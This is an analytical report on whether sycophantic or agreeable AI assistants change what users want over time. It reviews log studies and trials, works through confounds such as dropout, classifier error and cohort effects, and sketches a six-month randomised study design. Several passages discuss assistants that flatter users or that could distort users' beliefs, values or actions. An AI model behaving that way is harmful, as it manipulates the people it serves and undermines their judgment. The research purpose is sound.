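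The trend was stronger among 52 people who donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily from quarter to quarter (correlation 0.80), but the correlation doesn't measure how large the rise was.

Donors did not seem to want to use AI this way. After seeing an analysis of their own chats, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, and only 6 leaned towards wanting it to tell them what to do. Only 12 had correctly guessed their most frequent kind of request. These answers look more like signs of habit than of a growing preference for being told what to do. However, the label donors saw for oracle use was "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would admit to wanting.

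Cheng and colleagues also labelled 95,405 messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, which randomised how sycophantic the assistant was. Oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Both assistants that took sides therefore received a slightly larger share of these requests than the balanced one.

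The share also rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic assistant (a correlation of 0.62) but not with the balanced one (0.40). With only 12 points in each series, though, the two correlations don't differ significantly, so the trial doesn't establish that sycophancy makes people seek verdicts more and more often.

### Three months of heavy voice use

Attachment might be easier to find among the heaviest users. In an analysis published alongside the 28-day trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Automated classifiers checked each conversation for signs such as affectionate language or requests for emotional support. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations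 showing a given sign.

Most users' fitted lines were flat or sloped downwards, but the lines rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increases. Chance would also produce some of the increases. If one conversation in five shows a sign, and a person has four conversations on each of 14 days, the fitted line will typically rise or fall by about 17 percentage points over those days even if nothing has changed.

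The downward slopes may also partly result from how the group was selected. It was made up of people who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on a particular day. If that was an unusually emotional day for many of them, their later conversations would tend to look calmer.

### Habits that form early

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. People settled on a limited set of phrases within a few sessions, and phrases they had used early on were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur.

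*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found similar stability among 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The study included people who appeared in the logs between April and September 2024 after at least three months' absence and were therefore probably new. The complexity of a person's messages rose by 6% to 10% from the first quarter of their active days to the last. The change across all users over the same months was about three times as large. The difference between light and heavy users, which was present from the start, was about ten times as large.

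Copilot users also tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic by the end. Stigler and Becker's account of habit would predict this narrowing even if their tastes had not changed. The ChatGPT donors brought a wider range of topics over time, but they were long-term users of a product that had gained many new features.

Neither result rules out a preference shift. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that users' changes in different directions can cancel out in an average. A user could also keep typing the same kind of request for six months while coming to prefer a different kind of answer.

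### Traces outside the chat

Chatbots may also affect how people talk when they aren't using one. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They have since extended the work to 824,634 episodes, up to April 2026.

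The study used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. It combined other words, which ChatGPT does not especially favour, into a weighted mix whose popularity matched the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap in popularity between the word and the mix is ChatGPT's estimated effect.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the mix predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. But "delve" then fell to 15% below the prediction in the last six months of data, a reversal that a study ending at 18 months would have missed. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less.

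Speakers could have picked up these words from other people, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern.

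This result is closer to a preference shift than anything in the logs, because the chatbot's choice of word was random and people already know what a mug is. But the test came minutes after the game, and a slight leaning towards "mug" is very different from a taste for flattery.

Users' reactions to changes in an assistant are another source of evidence. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

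These posts are good evidence that some people were attached to a particular personality, but like users' requests for GPT-4o's warmth, they don't show whether using the chatbot created that taste. The percentages also count posts, not people. If the people writing negative posts had posted twice as often after the ChatGPT update, the negative share would have risen from 20% to 33% without anyone else becoming unhappy.

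### Who leaves and who joins

Dissatisfied users leave, so those who remain can seem to have changed when they have not. Anthropic (2026) compared users of its assistant, Claude, by how long ago they signed up. In one week of February 2026, conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had joined at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 points after further adjustments for model, type of use and country.

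Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but it acknowledges that its data exclude anyone who had given up. Suppose 60 of every 100 new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other 40 succeed in 60%, for an average of 72%. If half of the less successful group leaves, the average rises to 75% even though nobody has learned anything.

Donated histories also overrepresent people who keep using the assistant. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes anyone who gave up on ChatGPT after a month. Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their phrasing more in early sessions went on using the chatbot for longer, so even the writing style of long-term users is unrepresentative.

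People who join later can also differ from those who join early. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who used Copilot on only one to four days by when they started, the later starters showed the same trends as the whole population. New users had apparently changed the average while existing users stayed much the same.

In Anthropic's data, personal conversations rose from 35% of Claude use in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, partly because casual users were joining. Yet in February, people who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters less than the newest users did (38% compared with 44%). The rise over time suggests that people are turning to Claude for personal matters, and the gap between long-standing and new users suggests the opposite, but both could appear even if no individual had changed how they used it.

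### What changes around the user

Models and interfaces change too. The ChatGPT donors could follow a suggestion only if ChatGPT made one, and it made many more after the release of GPT-4o. Over the whole period, they followed about 43% of its suggestions. A rise in that percentage would be better evidence of a change in users than the rise from 11% to almost 50% of conversations. In addition, 35% of spoken exchanges were companion-like, compared with 14% of the others, so companion-like use could grow if more people start talking aloud to ChatGPT, even if their feelings about it stay the same.

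A person's tasks also change, which can confound comparisons over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Suppose Joan's rate is 8% when she discusses relationships and 1% otherwise. If relationships grow from 5% to 20% of her conversations, her overall rate will rise from about 1.4% to 2.4%, even if she treats each subject as before.

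Comparing only conversations on the same subject would remove the effect of changes in what users discuss, but it could also remove part of a real preference shift. A user may discuss her sister more because they have quarrelled, or because she has come to prefer the assistant's company to her friends'. The change in subject is evidence of a preference shift only in the second case, and controlling for subject could hide it.

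Users also get better at prompting, which can look like a change in preferences. In January, Joan asks what she should consider when quoting a price for a wedding. By July she knows the answer, so she lists her costs and asks what to charge. A classifier might record that she has moved from seeking advice to handing over a decision, but she has only learned to ask more efficiently.

### What the classifier sees

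These studies rely on language models to label conversations, and the labels are often wrong. GPT-4o's labels in the ChatGPT donor study were about 77% accurate on average. In the oracle study, the model and the human experts agreed on a little over 70% of prompts, and the experts agreed with each other about as often. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether tasks had been completed, and the two agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. The model often labelled a conversation "incomplete" because the user had said only "Hi", so a rise in the share of completed tasks could be partly due to fewer users sending only a greeting.

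A classifier whose error rates change over time can create a trend where none exists, while constant error rates mostly make a real trend harder to see. Suppose companion-like exchanges are always 6% of the total, and a classifier always detects three quarters of them. If it wrongly flags 1.3% of other exchanges in 2024 and 5% in 2025, the measured share will rise from 5.7% to 9.2%, almost exactly the rise Karnam and colleagues report.

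Karnam and colleagues' classifier could have deteriorated in this way, though there is no evidence that it did. GPT-4o read ChatGPT's side of the conversation as well as the user's, and ChatGPT's language was becoming more human-like. Users' language changes too, and a classifier may misread slang or ways of addressing a chatbot that became common after its training. Karnam and colleagues checked 50 conversations and report one accuracy figure for each type of label, so we can't tell whether accuracy changed from year to year.

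Developers sometimes also change how they measure usage. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) raised its sampling rate, introduced a new classifier and grouped ordinary chats with conversations from Cowork, another of its products.

### Tenure, joining date and calendar date

A single regression cannot fully separate the effect of using the assistant (measured by tenure) from differences between early and late adopters (joining date) and the effects of new models and world events (calendar date), because any two of these variables determine the third. For example, anyone who joined in January and is still a user in July has a tenure of six months.

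Suppose a log shows how often users choose agreeable replies over blunt ones:

| Joined | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| July 2025 | – | 41% | 45% |
| January 2026 | – | – | 42% |

Each group chooses agreeable replies more often the longer it stays. At least three explanations fit every number in the table perfectly. The effects below are in percentage points for each six months:

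| Explanation | Longer tenure | Later joining date | Later calendar date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the assistant changes people | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Newer models write better agreeable replies | 0 | −3 | +4 |
| A mixture of the two | +3 | 0 | +1 |

For example, people who joined in July 2025 chose agreeable replies 45% of the time in January 2026. Under the first explanation, that figure is a starting 40% plus 4 points for six months of use and 1 point for joining later. Under the second, it is 40% plus 8 points for the passage of a year, minus 3 points for joining later.

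Calendar date is joining date plus tenure, so an analyst can add any number to the effects of tenure and joining date, subtract it from the effect of calendar date, and get the same predictions. Adding more users doesn't solve this. Statistical software will usually drop one of the three variables or report an error, and the estimates then depend on which variable the analyst leaves out. A regression can still detect a sudden jump in the month of a new release, but it cannot attribute a steady trend to one of the three variables without information from outside the log, such as a randomised release.

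Each way of using logs confounds users' tenure with a different variable. Anthropic compared users in a single week, so those with longer tenure had always joined earlier. Phang and colleagues followed the same people over time, so their tenure increased in step with the calendar date.

Even Hicke and Tomlinson's evidence about later joiners is open to this objection. They compared people who used Copilot on only a few days, so those who joined later also used it at a later date. Changes to Copilot during 2024 could have produced the same pattern if established users' habits were too fixed to change in response. Such fixed habits are somewhat unlikely, because Zhu and colleagues found that switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 led established users to start experimenting again.

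## Separating changed preferences from user learning in logs

A randomised release can separate the effect of tenure from the effects of joining date and calendar date. Suppose a developer ran such a release and found that six months of use makes users pick agreeable replies 12 percentage points more often. The developer still wouldn't know whether the assistant had changed what users want or what they believe about its replies, because either change can produce the same clicks.

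### A model of one choice

Suppose the app shows Joan an agreeable reply and a blunt one about the price of a wedding. She can see that one is more agreeable, by A points on a ten-point scale. She can't see which is more accurate, but she believes that the blunt one is, by B points. The appeal of the agreeable reply over the blunt one is then

V = wA − vB

where w is the weight she gives to agreeableness and v is the weight she gives to accuracy. The two weights are her taste, and B is her belief. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise. With the kind of noise that economists often assume, the chance that she picks the agreeable reply is

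P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V/s))

where s is the amount of noise. If V is zero, she picks each reply half the time. In this table, A is 5 and s is 1 throughout.

| | w | v | B | V | Picks the agreeable reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| July, if she values agreeableness more | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 62% |
| July, if she trusts blunt replies less | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |

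A longer log with more varied pairs would not separate the two versions of July if Joan judges accuracy by tone. Suppose she believes that each extra point of agreeableness costs c points of accuracy, so that B = cA. Then

V = (w − vc)A

and her choices reveal only the combined quantity w − vc. It was 0 in January, when c was 0.6. It is 0.1 in July, either because w rose to 0.4 or because c fell to 0.4. A million more clicks would pin down the 0.1 more precisely without showing which of the two had changed.

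Adding experts' accuracy grades to the log doesn't solve the problem either, because the effect of true accuracy on Joan's choices depends both on how much she values it and on how well she can recognise it. If she learns to spot a wrong profit margin, she will pick accurate replies more often, just as she would if she had come to care more about accuracy.

Caplin, an economist at New York University, credits Block and Marschak with first highlighting, in 1960, how hard it is to separate beliefs from preferences in records of choices. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) recommends asking people for their expectations as probabilities, because many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices. An app could ask Joan how likely each reply is to have the margins right. It should ask after she has chosen, because asking earlier might make her think harder about accuracy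 than she normally would.

A change in noise can also look like a change in taste. Suppose Joan leans slightly towards the agreeable reply, with V at 0.25, and picks it 56% of the time. If she starts reading more carefully and the noise s falls by half, she will pick it 62% of the time, even though her taste and beliefs are the same. To tell the two changes apart, we can look at pairs in which she leans equally far towards the blunt reply. Less noise would lower her agreeable picks in those pairs from 44% to 38%, whereas a growing taste for agreement would raise them. A test set therefore needs some pairs in which most people pick the blunt reply.

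### Following the same users

The simplest method for logs is to compare each user with themselves at an earlier date. This removes stable differences between people, including differences between early and late joiners. It assumes that nothing else changed between the two dates. The result also applies to everyone who joined only if those who left would have changed in the same way as those who stayed.

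In 1981 the economist James Heckman distinguished two reasons why people's past choices predict their future ones. A choice may change the person who makes it, which economists call state dependence, or people may differ from the start, which they call heterogeneity. Suppose half of an assistant's users always have an 80% chance of picking the agreeable reply over a blunt one, and the other half always have a 20% chance. Across all users, the chance of an agreeable pick is 68% after another agreeable pick but only 32% after a blunt one. This difference looks like a strong habit even though no choice has affected the next one, and it disappears within each person's own record.

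In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that shoppers tended to repeat their past brand choices of packaged consumer goods more than stable differences in taste would explain, and that temporary swings in taste did not account for this. They compared three explanations. Buying a brand may make people like it more, comparing brands may take effort (Stigler and Becker's explanation of habit), or people may know less about brands they haven't bought. They concluded that only the first, which they call loyalty, fitted their data.

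Purchase records can sometimes provide evidence of a changed preference. The effect of learning should fade with experience, so learning can't explain why people who already know all the brands keep repeating their choices. This argument works better for groceries than for assistants. Margarine stays much the same for years, but developers change their assistants every few months, so users may never finish learning about them.

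Other economists model the learning itself. In the models of Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shoppers are unsure how good each brand is. Using a brand or seeing an advertisement gives them a noisy signal, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs new evidence against what they already believed. In the simplest version, quality is fixed and the nth signal closes a fraction

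1 / (n + k)

of the distance between the shopper's current belief and the signal. Here k is larger when signals are noisier or when the shopper was more certain at the outset. If k is 4, the first signal closes 20% of the distance, the tenth about 7% and the hundredth about 1%.

An analyst can look for two signs that a user is learning rather than changing preferences. A user learning about a fixed quality should change quickly at first and then very little, so a taste for agreeable replies that is still growing after 500 of them would be hard to explain as learning. The order in which the user sees the evidence also shouldn't matter. Ten wrong blunt replies should leave a user with the same belief in July whether they came in January or in June, while a habit would usually be affected more by replies seen in June.

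*Learning Models*, a survey of this research, points out that the Bayesian assumption imposes a special structure on how past choices affect present ones. Separating learning from changed preferences depends on that assumption as much as on the data, and the assumption could easily fail for assistants. After an update, a sensible user should give more weight to recent replies, because the old ones came from a different model. Joan's choices would then depend mostly on the replies she got in June, even if she was only learning. Shoppers in these models may also dislike uncertainty, which can keep them with a familiar brand even if they have not come to like it more.

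Logs that start partway through a person's history also make state dependence harder to estimate. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts for handling the missing history can bias these estimates by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records. A developer can avoid part of this problem by using each account's full history, but that won't include the person's use of rival assistants.

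There is also direct evidence that adjusting for differences between users isn't enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora. Researchers compared the effects of advertising measured in the randomised experiment with estimates from ordinary records. The methods used on the ordinary records, which included following the same people over time and adding rich statistical controls, often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

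### Holding prompts and replies fixed

Following Joan over time does nothing about her changing tasks. An analyst can hold the mix of tasks fixed by calculating her July choices as if she still had January's tasks:

adjusted July rate = sum over tasks of (January share of task × July rate for that task)

Suppose Joan picks the agreeable reply for 50% of her pricing questions and 75% of her personal ones, in both months. If personal questions grow from 20% to 40% of her questions, her overall rate rises from 55% to 60%. The adjusted rate, which keeps the first month's mix of questions, stays at 55%, so the whole rise came from the change in that mix.

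The method assumes that questions under one heading are alike, but "Pricing" might cover both Joan's open questions in January and her itemised ones in July. Narrower headings reduce this problem but leave fewer choices under each.

Fixed test pairs avoid the need for headings and remove the effect of new models. A developer could add them to live traffic by occasionally showing a stored pair of replies where the app would otherwise show two new ones. The app could show the stored question too and ask the user to judge the replies as a favour, but then only obliging users would answer. It could instead wait until someone asks nearly the same question, which is more natural but reaches only people who still ask such questions.

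With either approach, the developer has to assume that the stored replies appeal to people equally at both dates, which may be false. Podcasters started using "delve" and then largely stopped as it became notorious, and a stored reply full of such words would probably lose appeal even among people who had never used an assistant. Test pairs therefore work best with a comparison group that sees the same pairs on the same dates.

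### Randomising the assistant for months

To create that comparison group, the developer can randomly assign users to a tuned assistant or a neutral one and keep them on it for months. As in the shorter trials, natural drift and practice then largely cancel out when the two groups are compared. The developer should recruit new users because existing ones already have a history with the product.

The comparison requires the difference between the assistants to stay constant, which is hard to ensure. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long experiments test a changing product, because engineers keep improving it or its algorithm keeps learning from new data. If the tuned assistant became twice as agreeable in month four, the result in month six would not measure the effect of either version alone.

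User departures can also undo the randomisation. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that added advertisements between streams. Among users who were still active, the change raised ad clicks by an average of 0.32 in the first week but only 0.02 in the long run. The advertisements also drove users away, so expected clicks over a user's remaining time with the service fell by 0.70, a loss that an analyst looking only at active users would have missed.

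Dropout could create a false preference shift if people who hate flattery leave the tuned assistant but stay with the neutral one. The best remedy is to keep in touch with everyone originally randomized and pay those who left to judge the test pairs too.

Users leaving and joining also make early results unreliable. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that after a recommendation algorithm changes, the mix of users shifts gradually until it reaches a new balance. Tests run during this shift give a biased estimate of the new algorithm's long-run performance. Following a fixed set of new users avoids the bias from arrivals, but some of those users will still leave.

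A short test can also miss much of the effect because the effect may take months to build. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical experiments last from three days to three months, but changes to a social media feed's ranking can take about a month to produce half of their eventual effect on daily active users. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a one-week test will capture about 15% of the total and a six-month test about 98%.

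The workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change direction, but some do. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against low-quality content for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. None of these experiments measured preferences directly, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a preference might shift.

### Giving everyone the same assistant

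After six months, a difference between the two groups could come from their current assistants or from their earlier months of use. If everyone uses the same assistant for a common period after the experiment, any remaining difference comes from the earlier use.

Google developed this method to study advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether seeing more or worse advertisements changes how willing people are to click on later ones. That effect was much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the advertisements, and they found it basically impossible to separate the two by statistical modelling. So they changed the experiment:

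1. Both groups see the same advertisements at first, to check that the groups are alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the changed advertisements and the other sees the usual ones.
3. Both groups see the same advertisements again. Any difference in their clicks must come from what they saw earlier.

The drawback is that no results arrive until the end. Google solved this with another group, whose members changed every day. Each day, a random sample from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual advertisements saw the changed ones instead. On that day, they saw the same thing as the long-term group but had a different past. If L(t) is the long-term group's click rate on day t and D(t) is that day's temporary group's rate, the learned response is

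δ(t) = L(t) − D(t)

Hohnhold and colleagues (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured this difference for ten changes to Google's system. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. They report that people learned to ignore advertisements if the ones they had seen or clicked on were poor, and to pay attention if they were good. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half.

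The experiments identified people by browser cookies, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the quality of the advertisements predicted the results, which a bias from cookies would not explain. They also found that larger changes had larger effects. Cookie bias should be less of a problem for an assistant whose users log in.

Google's researchers call the learned response "user learning", but they use the term more broadly than this report does, to cover changes in both beliefs and preferences. Someone who saw three months of bad advertisements may expect the next one to be bad (a belief) or may have come to dislike advertisements of any quality (a preference). The response depended on ad quality, which suggests that beliefs played a large part. Google had little reason to separate beliefs from preferences, since both affect clicks.

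### Novelty, and a cheaper calculation

Microsoft's researchers have since measured learned responses without the daily groups. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, compare how much each group has changed since the start of the experiment:

δ(t) = (L(t) − L(0)) − (N(t) − N(0))

where N is the rate in the group that keeps the usual product. The table applies both methods to an invented experiment with assistants. Its figures are the percentage of live side-by-side choices that go to the agreeable reply.

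| Group | Week 1 | Week 26 | Week 26, if an update makes agreeable replies more appealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral assistant throughout | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| Agreeable assistant throughout | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreeable assistant for one day only | 52% | 55% | 57% |

Without the update, both methods estimate the learned response at 5 points. Google's method subtracts 55 from 60, and Microsoft's subtracts the neutral group's rise of 3 from the agreeable group's rise of 8. With the update, Google's method still gives 5, but Microsoft's gives 7 because it counts the update's immediate effect as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness, with the example of a product whose effect varies by season.

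They also say their method has more statistical power, but in simulations by Simionato and colleagues, its confidence intervals were about 40% wider than those of Google's method. The result probably depends on how many people join the experiment and when. Simionato and colleagues got intervals half as wide as Google's by combining comparisons between people who joined on many different days.

A change in how users respond to a feature need not reflect a change in their preferences. In an experiment on the msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. The extra clicks then fell quickly over the following days. Sadeghi and colleagues think people clicked because they expected their old email page, and stopped once they learned what the new button did. Microsoft ended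 the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

Such novelty effects would complicate a period in which all groups use the same assistant. If everyone moves to the neutral version, only the tuned group has to get used to a new manner. ChatGPT users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a colder model, and a measurement taken that week might have captured their irritation rather than their lasting preferences. Moving both groups to a third assistant would be fairer. The daily groups would have the opposite problem, since an assistant that changed its personality for one day would seem odd.

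Assistants also raise two difficulties that advertisements do not. First, if the shared assistant can read Joan's old conversations, it may imitate the manner she is used to, so the two groups will not be using the same thing. The developer would have to switch off memory during the common period. Second, people who have learned different ways of prompting will get different replies from the same model. Fixed test pairs avoid both difficulties because a user's history does not affect stored replies.

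### Separating learning from taste

People who use different assistants for six months can end up with different beliefs, skills and preferences. A difference between the groups in the common period could reflect any of these.

The most direct test is to tell people the hidden facts. In the model of Joan's choices, suppose the blunt reply is 3 points more accurate and she believes the researchers when they tell her so. If just her belief changed, she will go back to picking the agreeable reply 50% of the time. If just her weight on agreeableness changed, she will stay at 62%. If each accounted for half of the change in V, she will end up at 56%.

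Some people won't believe such a briefing, but asking participants for probabilities, as Manski recommends, would show how much it changed their beliefs. Suppose that before the briefing, people from the neutral group put the chance that a blunt reply is right at 70% on average, and people from the tuned group put it at 50%. After the briefing, the figures are 92% and 88%. The gap in beliefs has shrunk from 20 points to 4, and the gap in choices from 10 points to 6. If choices respond to beliefs at a steady rate, closing the remaining 4-point gap in beliefs would reduce the gap in choices by one more point, to 5.

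However, researchers can tell users only what they themselves know. Joan may pick agreeable replies because she has found that agreeable wording wins over her clients. A briefing about profit margins would not affect that choice, and the researchers would mistake what she had learned for a change in her preferences. Asking people to explain some of their choices might uncover reasons like this.

Another test is to offer replies from an unfamiliar assistant. Joan may have learned that her own assistant is unreliable when it is blunt, but she has no such experience of the new one. If she doesn't favour agreeable replies from the new assistant, her leaning probably came from what she had learned about the old one. If she still favours them, she may have a general taste for agreement, or she may have concluded that all chatbots are unreliable when blunt. The test can also miss a real change in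 preference, because someone who has grown fond of one assistant's voice may show no sign of it when judging another's.

Researchers could combine the two tests by randomly choosing who gets the briefing and who gets replies from the unfamiliar assistant. A gap that remains under both conditions is hard to attribute to anything people learned about accuracy or about one product.

The last test is whether the gap persists after people have spent some time with a different assistant. New experience should correct beliefs that no longer apply, while a preference might last. The test is imperfect because preferences can also fade, and beliefs can survive if people avoid the evidence against them. If Joan distrusts blunt replies and stops reading them, she will never find out that they have become accurate. The second assistant would have to show her some blunt replies and let her check whether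 they were right.

Even then, persistence mainly shows how long an effect lasts. A gap that disappears in three weeks matters less to users than one that remains after a year, whether a changed belief or a changed preference caused it.

### Dividing up a 12-point gap

In a hypothetical example that combines these methods, users with six months' experience of a tuned assistant pick the agreeable reply 62% of the time, and newcomers pick it 50%. When the experienced users joined, the developer was randomly assigning people to this assistant or a neutral one. Similar people left both groups, and both received the same updates.

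| Comparison | Rates compared | Gap | What the step removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced users and newcomers | 62% and 50% | 12 points | – |
| Experienced users now and in their first two weeks | 62% and 55% | 7 points | 5 points from who stays |
| The same, with the mix of prompts held fixed | 60% and 55% | 5 points | 2 points from changed prompts |
| Tuned group and neutral group, with the mix held fixed | 60% and 57% | 3 points | 2 points that also appear with the neutral assistant |
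| The same groups, after everyone learns the facts | 52% and 50% | 2 points | 1 point from mistaken or missing beliefs |

Users who joined six months ago, including those who later left, picked the agreeable reply an average of 50% of the time at the start. Those who stayed had started at 55%, so 5 of the 12 points were there before the assistant could have had much effect. With the neutral assistant, the rate rose from 55% to 57% on the same mix of prompts. That rise could come from natural drift, updates to both assistants or practice.

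The final 2 points might reflect a preference shift, but they could have other causes. Some users may have doubted the facts, or known something useful that the researchers didn't. Others may have learned to get more from an agreeable reply by asking follow-up questions. And some may now take "Which do you prefer?" as a question about tone.

Some of the points removed may also reflect changed preferences. If the tuned assistant led people to bring it more personal problems because they had come to prefer its company, some of the 2 points from changed prompts are part of the shift. The 2 points that appear with the neutral assistant could include a shift that both assistants cause. The size of each piece also depends partly on the order of the steps, because the same people may differ in several ways at once.

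How precisely would the developer have to measure the remainder? The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For 2 points, this means

standard error ≤ 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.7 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate.

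The developer should measure the last row of the table by comparing the two random groups on fixed test pairs after the briefing. Subtracting the four pieces from the original 12 points would combine the errors in five estimates. If each had a standard error of 0.5 points and the errors were independent, the remainder would have a standard error of 1.1 points, and its confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 4.2.

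Showing that the briefing removed 1 point is harder than detecting the 2 points that remain. Detecting the reduction would require a standard error of about 0.36 points on the difference between the gaps before and after the briefing. A study could therefore find good evidence of a remaining gap but be unable to tell whether mistaken beliefs contributed to the original one.

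## Planning a six-month study and judging its result

None of the randomised trials of assistants described so far lasted much longer than a month, and none asked its groups to judge the same stored replies before and after. A study that did both could show whether an assistant changes what people want. It would randomly assign participants to three groups:

- a tuned assistant, which the developer trained on user reactions
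- a neutral assistant, built from the same model without that part of the training
- little or no use of any assistant

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of training the assistant on users' reactions. Comparing the neutral group with the third would show the effect of using an assistant without that training.

| Date | What participants do |
| --- | --- |
| Month 0 | Judge fixed test pairs twice, before learning which group they are in |
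| Months 1 and 3 | Judge new pairs from the same pool |
| Month 6 | Judge more pairs, half of them after learning the facts about the replies |
| Months 6 to 7 (common period) | Use the same third assistant, with memory switched off |
| Month 7 | Judge pairs again, half of them with the facts |

The tests at months 1 and 3 help distinguish a shift that keeps growing from an early reaction that levels off, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found within a week.

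The study should pay people for taking the tests and let them use their assistant as they like. Daily reminders to chat, like those in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, would add up to about 180 over six months, and the chats they prompted would have little in common with Joan's.

The third group is the hardest to run. Paying each member $40 a week, the amount Zhao and colleagues' participants had to accept, would cost $1,040 over six months, and the most attached users would still refuse. A weekly limit on use would be cheaper and easier to tolerate, but the groups would differ less. This group's result at month 7 would also be hard to interpret, because its members would be returning to assistants after a long break.

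### What a developer can do that outsiders cannot

A developer can train two versions of a model that differ only in how much weight training gave to user reactions, as Meta did with heart reactions. Outside researchers have to imitate the effect of that training. Kirk and colleagues steered an open model far smaller than the leading ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues gave written instructions to a dated version of GPT-4o. Both methods produce a trait the researchers chose, such as warmth or agreement. Training on millions of real reactions might produce a different trait, such as the unnecessary goodbyes that Meta saw.

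Developers can also keep both versions unchanged for six months, assign people to one when they sign up, and see how everyone uses the product, including people who skip the tests. Outside researchers depend on the developer to keep a version available. Researchers who build their own chatbot instead need to check that people react to it as they would to a familiar product. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a four-week study that did this by comparing 139 people's responses to a purpose-built chatbot with their responses to their own AI companions.

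Outsiders have a large advantage because they don't profit from the answer. It would be sensible for the developer to supply the assistants and handle the random assignment, while an independent team keeps the test pairs, publishes its analysis plan in advance and analyses the data.

Researchers can't easily stop participants from using rival products. If 30% of the neutral group also used a rival that affected them as much as the tuned assistant would have, a true effect of 0.19 standard deviations would be measured as 0.13. The study would then need about twice as many people to detect it.

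### How many people the study needs

To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group at the end is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations, and 1.96 + 0.84 is the same multiplier of 2.8 as before, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An effect of 0.19, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for turning to AI for advice, requires about 435 people per group. An effect of 0.10 requires about 1,570.

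The study must recruit more people than its analysis needs because some will drop out. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 89% of those who enrolled finished. If the same share stayed each month, about half (0.89⁶) would remain after six months.

| | d = 0.19 | d = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed per group at the end | 435 | 1,570 |
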